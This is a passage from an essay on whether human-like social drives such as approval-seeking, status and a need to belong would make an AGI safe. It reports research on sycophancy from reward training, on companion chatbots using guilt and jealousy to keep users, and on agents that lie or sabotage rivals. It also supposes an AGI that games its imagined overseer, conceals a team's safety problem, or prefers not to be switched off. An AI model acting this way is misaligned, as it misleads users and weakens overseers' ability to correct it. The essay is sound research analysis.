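Flattery may also change the people who receive it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues, "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". If people come to depend on an AGI that flatters them, their approval becomes a worse guide to whether it is doing them any good, even if the AGI never planned this.

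### What stronger training does

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With a small β, the result depends on averages: if answers that agree with a false belief get a higher average reward than corrections, the model will agree more often.

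With a larger β, the average can be misleading, because the formula gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers get 0, but the tenth is so charming that it gets 3. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.3, and yet, with these invented numbers:

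| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 85% |

This model becomes more truthful with gentle training but flatters people after strong training on the same rewards. An AGI that planned well would search for high-scoring actions much harder than the early chatbots did, so it might flatter people even if its supervisors usually rewarded honesty.

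Optimizing language models for a reward model's scores has had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Some forms increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training, including imitation of human text, probably contributed.

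Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic. But measuring sycophancy by their definition requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. An AGI's supervisors often wouldn't know this, especially if they had built it to discover things they couldn't.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

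Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, think the usual story puts too much blame on raters. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Their team at Meta scored how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human choices:

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
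|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (people using chatbots) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Sharma and colleagues also analysed the first collection, and both teams found a modest preference for agreement in it. The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by a margin of 23.4 percentage points, while people in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

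This is fairly good news for Byrnes, who expects engineers to be able to choose whose approval an AGI wants, because they could choose people who like being corrected. However, a supervisor who talks to an AGI about his own work is more like a Chatbot Arena user than a paid annotator, and Chatbot Arena users rewarded mistaken agreement the most.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for the worry about helpful assistants. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another language model as the judge. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately looked for values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The researchers also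 cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Putting a matching profile of the user just before the question had the largest effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation that revealed someone else's personality also increased it, while a long stretch of neutral text slightly reduced it. An AGI that had worked with Hugh for years would know far more about him than any such profile contains.

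### From ratings to Approval Reward

Human ratings are a behaviorist reward, so a sincere compliment and a calculated one get the same score if they read the same. With Approval Reward, the thought "I'm only saying this to please him" could itself trigger a punishment.

But this works only if imagined disapproval is strong enough. Suppose that Hugh shows the AGI a bad design. Praising it would please him, for a reward of 0.6, and criticising it would annoy him, for a reward of −0.3. If p is the strength of the AGI's pride in being honest, the totals are

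praise: 0.6 − p

criticism: −0.3 + p

so the AGI criticises the design only if p is greater than 0.45. Its pride would have to be about as strong as its response to Hugh's actual mood. Yet Byrnes thinks imagined approval is normally much weaker than approval from someone in the room, which would explain why even proudly honest people flatter their idols. He could reply that imagined approval comes far more often. Engineers could also set p higher in an AGI than it is in most people.

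Hugh's own standards also matter. If he thinks good employees are agreeable, the AGI will imagine him approving of its flattery, and pride will make the problem worse.

The behavior of language models is therefore strong evidence that rewarding people's visible approval produces some sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence about Approval Reward, because no developer has trained a model with a reward that depends on imagined judgment in this way.

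### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agents are the main answer to the fear that an AGI seeking approval would manipulate people. The Arbital article *Approval directed agents* calls the AI Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur takes whatever action Hugh would rate most highly. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, so Arthur can consider what Hugh would think if he had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to decide. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, so that Hugh could then oversee a more capable successor to Arthur.

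Arthur chooses actions by how Hugh would rate them now, not by the approval they would eventually bring. Suppose Arthur considers brainwashing Hugh. Hugh would be delighted with him afterwards, but the present Hugh would hate the plan and give it a low rating, so Arthur rejects it.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes builds on an analysis that Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, published in 2018. Demski compares this idea with an older solution to wireheading, which is what happens when an agent tampers with its own measure of success:

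| What the agent is trying to get | How it could cheat | How to remove the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A high score from its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes | Edit the function | Evaluate each plan with the function as it is now |
| A high rating from a human | Deceive or brainwash the human | Evaluate each plan by what the human, as they are now, would think of it |

Byrnes argues that human pride already works like the second solution. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. A few words of praise from Hugh might change Alex's life, and Alex may be sure he could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be, and the plan feels bad. Alex might go ahead anyway for strong enough reasons, but his wish for Hugh's respect counts against deceiving him.

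If Byrnes is right about people like Alex, a generally intelligent agent can want someone's approval without wanting to manipulate them. This doesn't show that an AGI would turn out that way. Byrnes says the essay contains no plan for aligning AGI and that he doesn't know whether the idea leads to one.

Demski raised two problems that remain open. The first is that no human could evaluate all of an AGI's plans. Byrnes estimates that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful AGIs would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AGIs would have to rely on a learned imitation of Hugh, which will sometimes be wrong about him.

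The second is that Hugh may not understand the plans. If an AGI inventing new technology wants to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), a faithful imitation of Hugh won't know what to think. One commenter suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that the imitation can follow, since the AGI must have built the new concept out of simpler ones. This might help, but Hugh can follow and enjoy a false explanation, so the AGI would again have a reason to please him.

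Another commenter asked whether people have the same limitation. Perhaps the most brilliant people tend to choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can recognise good mathematics. If so, humans don't show that the second problem can be solved. Byrnes agreed that this might be part of the explanation, but thinks many mathematicians simply love mathematics.

He also said his point was narrower. A physicist might try to behave as Jesus would want, but Jesus never evaluated a theory of physics. The imagined judge in this example approves of a kind of character and has no view on the technical work. An AGI like this might be honest with Hugh about ideas that Hugh can't assess, but neither of them could tell from its honesty whether the ideas were good.

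### Gaming the imagined judge

If the judge is part of the AGI's own mind, the AGI might manipulate that part instead of Hugh. The commenter who asked about mathematicians also worried that when imagined approval diverges from what is good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". Unlike real people, a fictional character never complains about what you do. The commenter also knew of nobody working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes replied that it is enough for his purposes if a few people sometimes act this way, because that shows a brain can do it and gives him something to study.

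Adding a feedback loop would bring its own risks, as it would for engineers who kept updating their labels for an AGI's concepts of feelings. If the AGI keeps updating its imagined Hugh to match the real Hugh's reactions, it may learn that Hugh enjoys flattery, and the imagined Hugh will start to approve of flattery. If the updates stop, the imagined Hugh will slowly go out of date. In *Notes*, Byrnes calls both options in this general dilemma intuitively unacceptable, and he hasn't found a way out.

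A powerful planner would also be more likely than Alex to find plans that the judge wrongly approves of. Among thousands of possible plans, a few will look good to the imagined Hugh only because he has misunderstood them. An AGI that picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to find these, much as strong training finds the rare charming answer, even if the AGI has no wish to deceive.

The more direct method is to replace the judge. One reader of *6 reasons* did this by imagining the approval of a fictional character instead of the person they used to imagine. The reader described the result as "a mess", with very selfish motives alongside parts of their old morality, but didn't consider the attempt a failure.

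An approval-directed agent shouldn't do this. The old judge should have disapproved of the replacement, just as the imagined Hugh disapproves of deceiving the real one. Perhaps the reader's old judge had no opinion about being replaced, or other desires were stronger. In a footnote to *6 reasons*, Byrnes says that whom we admire depends partly on what the people we already admire would think, which gives the drive only a mild tendency to preserve itself.

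People also change whose approval they seek in real life. Byrnes notes that someone whose friends disapprove of her interests may lose touch with them and find new friends who think the interests are cool. She hasn't manipulated anyone, but her old friends' disapproval no longer restrains her.

Approval Reward may work in people partly because it is hard to cheat. The reader who worried about an AGI editing its own mind pointed out that people can't edit theirs, and that they usually see through each other, so someone who pretends to be a billionaire tends to get caught. An AGI might be able to edit its own mind and to deceive people without getting caught.

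Engineers would therefore need the AGI to admire someone who would object to being replaced, and to recognise a replacement even if it happened gradually. They would also have to protect its beliefs about that person. Byrnes notes that Alex's pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, whether or not he is right. Someone could therefore make an AGI proud of lying, without changing its code, by convincing it that Hugh had always admired clever lies.

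## Would a drive for status make AI agents compete for rank?

If several AGIs work for Hugh and each wants him to admire it, they might try to do better work, or they might hide each other's successes and claim each other's ideas. Which they do depends largely on whether they want his admiration or want to rank above the others.

### Why rank is zero-sum

An agent can move up a ranking only if another moves down. The ranks of ten agents, from 1 to 10, always add up to 55, however well the agents perform.

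Take two agents, A and B, with outputs x and y. Each agent's reward is its own output minus the other's:

reward of A = x − y

reward of B = y − x.

The two rewards add up to zero, whatever the agents produce. A gains a point either by making one more unit or by destroying one of B's, so sabotage is the better strategy if destroying a unit takes less effort than making one.

For example, suppose each agent has made 10 units and has an hour left, in which it can either make 2 more or destroy 3 of the other's:

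| | Output of A | Output of B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| A sabotages, B works | 10 | 9 | +1 | −1 | 19 |
| Both sabotage | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A and B each get one more point by sabotaging than by working, whatever the other does. If both sabotage, they get the same reward as if they had both worked, but 10 units are gone.

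A weaker concern for rank does less damage, at least at first. If A's reward is x − wy, an hour of work adds 2 to its reward and an hour of sabotage adds 3w, so A sabotages B only if w is more than 2/3. But if A became capable enough to destroy 100 units in an hour, it would sabotage B whenever w was more than 0.02. A mild concern for rank that was harmless in a weak agent could therefore become disastrous as the agent grew more capable.

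The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about the same problem in human societies in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to a person depends on how that person ranks against others. Economic growth can make refrigerators available to everyone, but not top jobs. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

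Admiration is different, because Ruth can admire both Ana and Bob. But a person's attention is limited. If Hugh divides an eight-hour day equally among 100 AGIs, each gets less than five minutes. In Byrnes's theory, the strongest social rewards come when another person is paying attention to you, so these AGIs would have a reason to compete for Hugh's time.

Imagined approval has no such limit, since all 100 AGIs can imagine impressing Hugh at once. Pride might therefore make them less competitive, unless they took pride in being better than each other.

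### Prestige and dominance

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research on whether people want status for its own sake and concluded that the desire is fundamental. They defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, as distinct from power and wealth. People's well-being and self-esteem appear to depend on their status, and people react strongly to threats to it. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern across cultures, ages and personalities, and argued that a need to belong doesn't explain it.

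This is evidence that the drive for status is widespread, but it doesn't show what mechanism in the brain produces it. Byrnes doubts that status itself could be an innate goal, since it is a learned concept.

Byrnes divides the drive for status in two, following a theory in psychology that distinguishes prestige from dominance. Prestige is rank that others grant out of admiration, and dominance is rank that someone takes by making others afraid. Byrnes thinks people seek prestige mainly because of Approval Reward, which widely admired people get more often. On this account, a person can seek prestige without any part of their brain calculating their rank.

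He traces the desire for dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests a circuit for it that works much like the compassion / spite circuit, except that a person gets the reward when someone else seems afraid or submissive.

Such a drive would make evolutionary sense, because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without fighting. Byrnes noticed that the circuit could misfire. If a bully threatened both Ana and her friend, Ana would find her friend's fear rewarding. He suggests the circuit might switch off whenever Ana is afraid herself. He calls this part of his theory speculative and says he hasn't thought about it much.

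Programmers could leave this drive out of an AGI. However, an AGI that got no reward from people's fear could still frighten them as a means to an end, for example to stop them from interfering with a plan. Sympathy Reward would discourage this, since frightened people feel bad, but it might not be strong enough to prevent it.

Dominance could also influence whose approval an AGI wanted. Byrnes thinks people care most about approval from those who make an encounter feel high-stakes. He suspects that we have an innate reaction to tall people, for instance, because they could beat us up. If engineers copied this part of the human design, the AGI would be most eager to please whoever had the most power over it. The engineers could avoid this by setting how much each person's approval counts.

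### Can an AGI want approval without playing status games?

In a status game, people compete for standing by doing something that matters mainly because others in the group admire it. Approval Reward doesn't require such contests, because its formula has no term for how much approval others get.

Byrnes gives an example of someone who wants an audience but doesn't need to impress it. An eight-year-old boy begs an adult to watch him beat the boss of a video game. The adult watches, but says both before and after that he doesn't care whether the boy can do it. The boy still beams. Byrnes thinks the boy's excitement affects his sense of what the adult feels. An AGI with this trait would enjoy sharing its discoveries without needing to outrank anyone, though it might bore people without noticing.

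Approval Reward can still lead to rivalry when the audience makes comparisons. If Hugh praises only the best report of the week, an AGI that wants his praise has the same incentives as one that wants to rank first. People can also earn approval by putting others down. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone whose friends like baggy jeans mocks a stranger for wearing skinny ones and feels proud because he imagines his friends approving.

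Status contests can be about almost anything. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines someone who is proud of their encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older children at school are into them. Dai raises a more serious case when he worries that morality is largely a status game.

A simple model shows why the result is hard to predict. Suppose that doing X costs an AGI c, and that it gets approval worth b × q, where q is the share of its peers who admire X. It will do X if

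bq > c.

With b = 1 and c = 0.3, an AGI joins in once more than 30% of its peers admire X. The formula doesn't include whether X is useful, so a group of AGIs could put great effort into something worthless because enough of them happened to start admiring it. Engineers could prevent this by making the AGIs indifferent to each other's approval, but the AGIs would still join in human status games.

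The best argument for keeping some desire for prestige is that people can't take prestige by force. Someone who wants admiration has to offer something that others value, such as skill or generosity. Scientists publish their discoveries partly for credit, and everyone else can then use them. Rewards for reputation also helped simulated agents keep a shared river clean.

Rivalry can also be productive. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review of research on how AI agents behave, describes a simulated market in which competing agents copied each other but also tried to stand out. Product quality improved overall, though the winners tended to take most of the rewards. The review also describes agents that lied about their identities and made up stories to eliminate rivals.

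Even so, Byrnes lists status-seeking among the human traits we probably don't want in an AGI. An AGI that sought status could win admiration by only seeming skilled or generous, or by altering its admirers.

### What happens when language models compete for an audience?

Rivalry between AI agents could have at least three causes, and a different change should remove each one:

| Cause | What should remove the rivalry |
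|---|---|
| The agent has a drive for rank | Taking the drive out of its reward function |
| The agent imitates competitive people | Training it without human text |
| The task rewards winning | Removing the prize for winning |

An agent that only wants to finish its task will compete if the task requires it. Experiments that assign agents a competitive task therefore can't, by themselves, show that agents want rank.

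In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

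Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content. With the second version of the training, the results were:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Type of problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
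| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou report that such problems appeared even though they had told the models to be truthful.

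The abstract makes the trade-off between popularity and honesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. The 188.6% increase in disinformation it reports for social media is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any better.

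El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests the persuasive gains weren't limited to simulated customers, but doesn't show whether false claims caused them.

Neither model needed a desire for rank to behave this way. During training, each model wrote the competing messages itself and learned to write more like the winning one. This is close to ordinary training on human ratings, so the results are at least as relevant to sycophancy as to rivalry. They also weaken the argument that prestige rewards real skill, because an audience can reward only what it notices.

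### What happens when language models are rivals?

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, compared debates with and without an explicit contest. In one set-up, four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) held an ordinary group debate. In the other, the researchers told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. The overall scores were:

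| Task | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The contest also made the answers worse. The factuality score for the persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

The fair judge commented on each proposal's quality after every round. This made the models less aggressive and their answers to the open research questions more factual, but halved accuracy on the factual questions to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses needed for hard searches. They also tried a biased judge who favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, and this encouraged flattery.

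In ordinary debates without the threat, the models boasted only slightly, so most of the rivalry came from the task. Imitation may explain the form it took, since the models had read many human arguments full of boasts and insults.

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for envy more directly. They asked eight language models to choose how many points they and another model would get. One set of options was:

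| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | +5 |

A model whose only goal is points should choose A. A model rewarded only for the difference, like the two agents in the earlier example, should choose D, even though it loses a point by doing so.

Each model first chose without any information about a competition. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it change again. They ran 896 of these conversations for each set of options. Some models gave up points to reduce the other's advantage, while others took as many points as they could. When asked directly, most models denied being envious.

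A drive for rank could produce the spiteful choices, but so could a reasonable guess about the aim of the game. The points could not be exchanged for anything, and a model that had just been told it was behind may have concluded that the aim was to win. The first choice is better evidence about whether the model has such a drive, because the model made it before any mention of competition. Even then, it might have been imitating people who play such games.

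Ramamoorthy and colleagues also adapted four psychological questionnaires about envy, including one about siblings. A language model has no siblings, so its answers to that one probably reflect what people write about theirs.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a social network for AI agents that resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, and votes add to an agent's score, called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook has claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage and displayed a karma leaderboard there.

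Some agents on Moltbook look like keen status-seekers. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the agents that did the most to connect others in the network. One described itself as "The King of Moltbook", and another said it was "speedrunning Moltbook karma". But a human owner could have written or requested these descriptions.

The voting looks much less like a struggle for rank. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, while the most popular post received 7,858. Agents cast about 3.2 million upvotes on posts but only 19,340 downvotes, or about 0.6% of the total. Downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit.

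The agents rarely downvoted each other, though this would have been an easy way to sabotage rivals if they had wanted to outrank them. They may lack a drive for rank, but developers also train language models to be agreeable, and many agents may have just followed instructions that mentioned only upvotes. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), for example, the researchers told agents to upvote everything they found interesting and to follow any agent they had upvoted several times.

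Moltbook still developed a steep hierarchy. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers. It also found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, which it interpreted as a sign that karma reflects trust. Visibility could also explain these figures, because the site ranks posts by score, so a post that gets a few early votes reaches more agents and collects more votes. Luck could then produce a hierarchy even if no agent cared about its position.

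It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), however, notes that only the site's interface limits direct human participation and that the site's rapid growth raises questions about the data.

Researchers could learn more by hiding the karma scores from a random half of the agents. If those agents then posted less, or stopped chasing popular topics, the scores must have been motivating the others in some sense. But a model that imitates Reddit users would also respond to a visible score. To rule out imitation, researchers would need agents that had never learned from human text, like the envious agents in Harvest. Those agents gave up some of their own reward to fine agents that took too many apples, but engineers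 had written a dislike of being behind into their reward function.

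## What would a need to belong do to an AGI?

Suppose Ana spends a month alone in a mountain hut. She knows everyone at home thinks well of her, but after two weeks she badly wants company. Approval Reward doesn't easily explain this, because nobody has stopped approving of her. She misses being with people and having a place among them. Psychologists call this motive a need to belong. It works like hunger, growing while Ana is alone and fading once she has had enough company.

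Liu, Dulac and colleagues (2025) found that mice seek more contact after a longer time alone, much as they eat more after a longer fast. Some of the neurons they identified are active during isolation, while others respond when company returns.

### What the drive could add

A need to belong could keep an AGI talking to people who criticise it. Suppose Hugh has found fault with the AGI's work, and it expects another conversation with him to bring −0.3 of Approval Reward. If approval is all it wants, it will avoid him. Now add a need for contact that makes a conversation worth 0.1 more for each day spent apart:

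reward for talking to Hugh = −0.3 + 0.1 × (days apart).

After three days the two terms cancel out, and from then on the AGI would rather face the criticism than stay away.

Regular social contact might also keep an AGI's pride from drifting. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist who argues that pride eventually needs real experiences of winning approval and getting caught, and that people start behaving badly or strangely without social contact. An AGI that needed company would have a reason to keep seeking it, but flatterers would satisfy that need just as well as honest critics would.

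Byrnes would leave out loneliness and love and keep only a simpler drive, the mild reward for paying attention to people. He suggests that in the brain, the reflex that turns our attention to a person could connect to neurons that produce pleasure. He thinks this drive explains why most people's minds wander to other people when they have nothing else to do, and why people with a weak version of it are worse at guessing what others feel.

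Detje and Hinton give attachment a much larger role, Detje through a need for affiliation and Hinton through maternal instincts, but neither has shown that an AGI would need such a bond to behave well.

It is also unclear how much safer Byrnes's simpler drive would be. Compare an AGI that likes company with one that dislikes being alone, using invented rewards per hour:

| | With people | Alone | Switched off |
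|---|---|---|---|
| Likes company | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes being alone | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The AGI that likes company and the one that dislikes being alone both value an hour with people 0.1 more than an hour alone, so they have the same reason to arrange for company. But the first would rather stay on than be switched off while people are around, and the second would rather be switched off than left alone.

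A need that works like hunger differs from both, because it can be satisfied. Once the AGI had enough company, it would leave Hugh in peace. But its need would be strongest when he had been away longest, and the AGI's thinking speed could make this much worse. If the need grew with the amount of thinking the AGI had done, and the AGI thought 100 times faster than a person, eight hours of Hugh's sleep would feel like 800 hours alone, or about 33 days. Engineers could make the need depend on clock time instead, but they would have to think of this in advance.

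### Clinging and jealousy

Some AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, already act as if they needed company. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) describes a study of six popular companion apps by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his team. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. De Freitas found manipulative replies in more than 37% of these conversations.

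The rate of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The 37% figure excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and gave no manipulative replies. A companion app can evidently keep people company without trying to stop them from leaving.

The team then asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting:

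| Companion's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

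All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a friendly goodbye did, but the neediest one was the least effective. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the team found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept them there. Many were just being polite, and one reassured the companion while trying to leave. In a later experiment, needy and coercive replies made people most want to stop using the app.

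Fifteen minutes may be too short for guilt to develop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbots exploit users' attachment and guilt by seeming invested in the relationship. Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had become romantically involved with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

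One woman said that her AI companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another woman began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion reacted jealously to him. In the most extreme case, a companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it. The experience left her scared to try another AI relationship.

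These 16 people may not be typical, since some had posted publicly about their relationships and all chose which conversations to share. The study shows how this behaviour can affect users, but it isn't evidence that the systems feel a need. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest several other causes. Companies may train companions to keep users engaged, the training text contains many depictions of jealous lovers, and some users choose possessive characters. The behaviour can also earn companies money. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed used up her free messages making up with her companion after arguments and then had to pay for more.

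An AGI with a real need for company could plan years ahead to get it, for example by making itself indispensable to Hugh and quietly discouraging his other friendships. Sympathy Reward would count against this plan if it made Hugh unhappy, but he might enjoy depending on the AGI.

Knox and colleagues propose that an AI companion should instead be glad when its user spends time with friends. Chen and Hiniker add that it should let people leave and match the level of intimacy they want. Developers can train a chatbot to talk this way. If an AGI needed company, they would also have to make sure it didn't resent its user's friends.

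### Whose company would it want?

AI companions also show that people can satisfy a need for company with something very different from a person. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half the users of Replika, a companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion. Until recently, only people could hold a conversation, so human drives did not have to exclude software.

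An AGI with a need to belong might prefer other AGIs to people, because they would think at its speed and be available while people slept. Engineers could try to design the need so that only human company satisfied it, whereas any face satisfied the social drive of the robot Kismet. But the AGI might then prefer a simulation of someone it knew to the real person, because the simulation would always have time for it.

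A need to belong can also make people loyal to one group at others' expense. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by something trivial such as their taste in paintings. The boys tended to give more money to others in their own group, even though they didn't know who those boys were and gained nothing themselves.

Suppose an AGI discovers that its team has hidden a safety problem. Reporting the problem would protect strangers, for 0.4 of Sympathy Reward, and make the AGI proud of its honesty, for another 0.3. But if the team would then shut it out, at a cost of 0.9, the total is

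0.4 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.2,

and the AGI keeps quiet. Without the need to belong, the total would be +0.7. Leaving out spite wouldn't help, because the AGI has nothing against the strangers and simply wants to keep its place on the team.

Engineers might try to make the AGI feel that it belongs to humanity as a whole. This would remove the conflict between the team and the strangers, but it is hard to see how the drive would work, because a need for regular contact leads to attachment to particular people, and nobody can keep in touch with eight billion people.

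### Would it be wrong to make such a mind?

If an AGI could feel lonely, its loneliness would matter for its own sake as well as for its effects on people. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AGI would feel anything, and Knox and colleagues take no position on whether AI companions do. They describe a user who worried about what would happen to their Replika companion if the two could no longer talk. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it fearfully objected to being turned off. Many of these people said they felt compassion for it.

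Knox and colleagues warn that such feelings could lead people to remove an AI's safety constraints. An AGI that seemed lonely might therefore be harder to control, whether or not its loneliness was real. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that designers should build AIs that provoke emotional reactions appropriate to the AIs' moral status. Designers should then avoid making a system without feelings beg for company or making one with feelings seem like a mere tool. This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows whether an AGI would have feelings.

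Schwitzgebel and Garza also object to making an AGI crave its makers' approval. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they argue that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a person should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers gave it. They especially worry that people will be tempted to create AIs that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators.

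Approval Reward could easily undermine an AGI's self-respect. In Byrnes's theory, people see themselves largely as they imagine their friends and idols see them. If Hugh thinks of the AGI as a tool, it may come to take pride in being a good tool. Byrnes's "disagreeable nerd" would be more independent, since it would take pride in telling Hugh when he is wrong, but its designers would still have decided whose opinion it cared about.

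The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. If he is right, an AGI's eagerness to serve wouldn't justify its servitude, because its makers designed that eagerness.

Steve Petersen disagrees. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and later work, he argues that it can be permissible to build intelligent robots that want to serve people. Such a robot does what it wants, and few ethical theories can easily explain what would be wrong with creating it. Defenders of this view can add that people don't choose their deepest desires either, since they get them from genes and upbringing.

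But parents don't usually design a child's desires for their own benefit, and children can outgrow much of what they were taught. An AGI's engineers would have a safety reason to prevent it from outgrowing its social drives. Byrnes hopes that an AGI would want to keep these drives, while Schwitzgebel and Garza want it to be free to question the values it was given. An AGI could perhaps do both by examining its drives and deciding to keep them, but engineers who gave it that freedom couldn't be sure it would keep them.

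Some self-respect might be worth building into an AI even if it feels nothing. Knox and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who get used to an AI companion that accepts any treatment may start to expect the same from other people. They suggest that a companion could respond to abuse by ending the conversation for a while.

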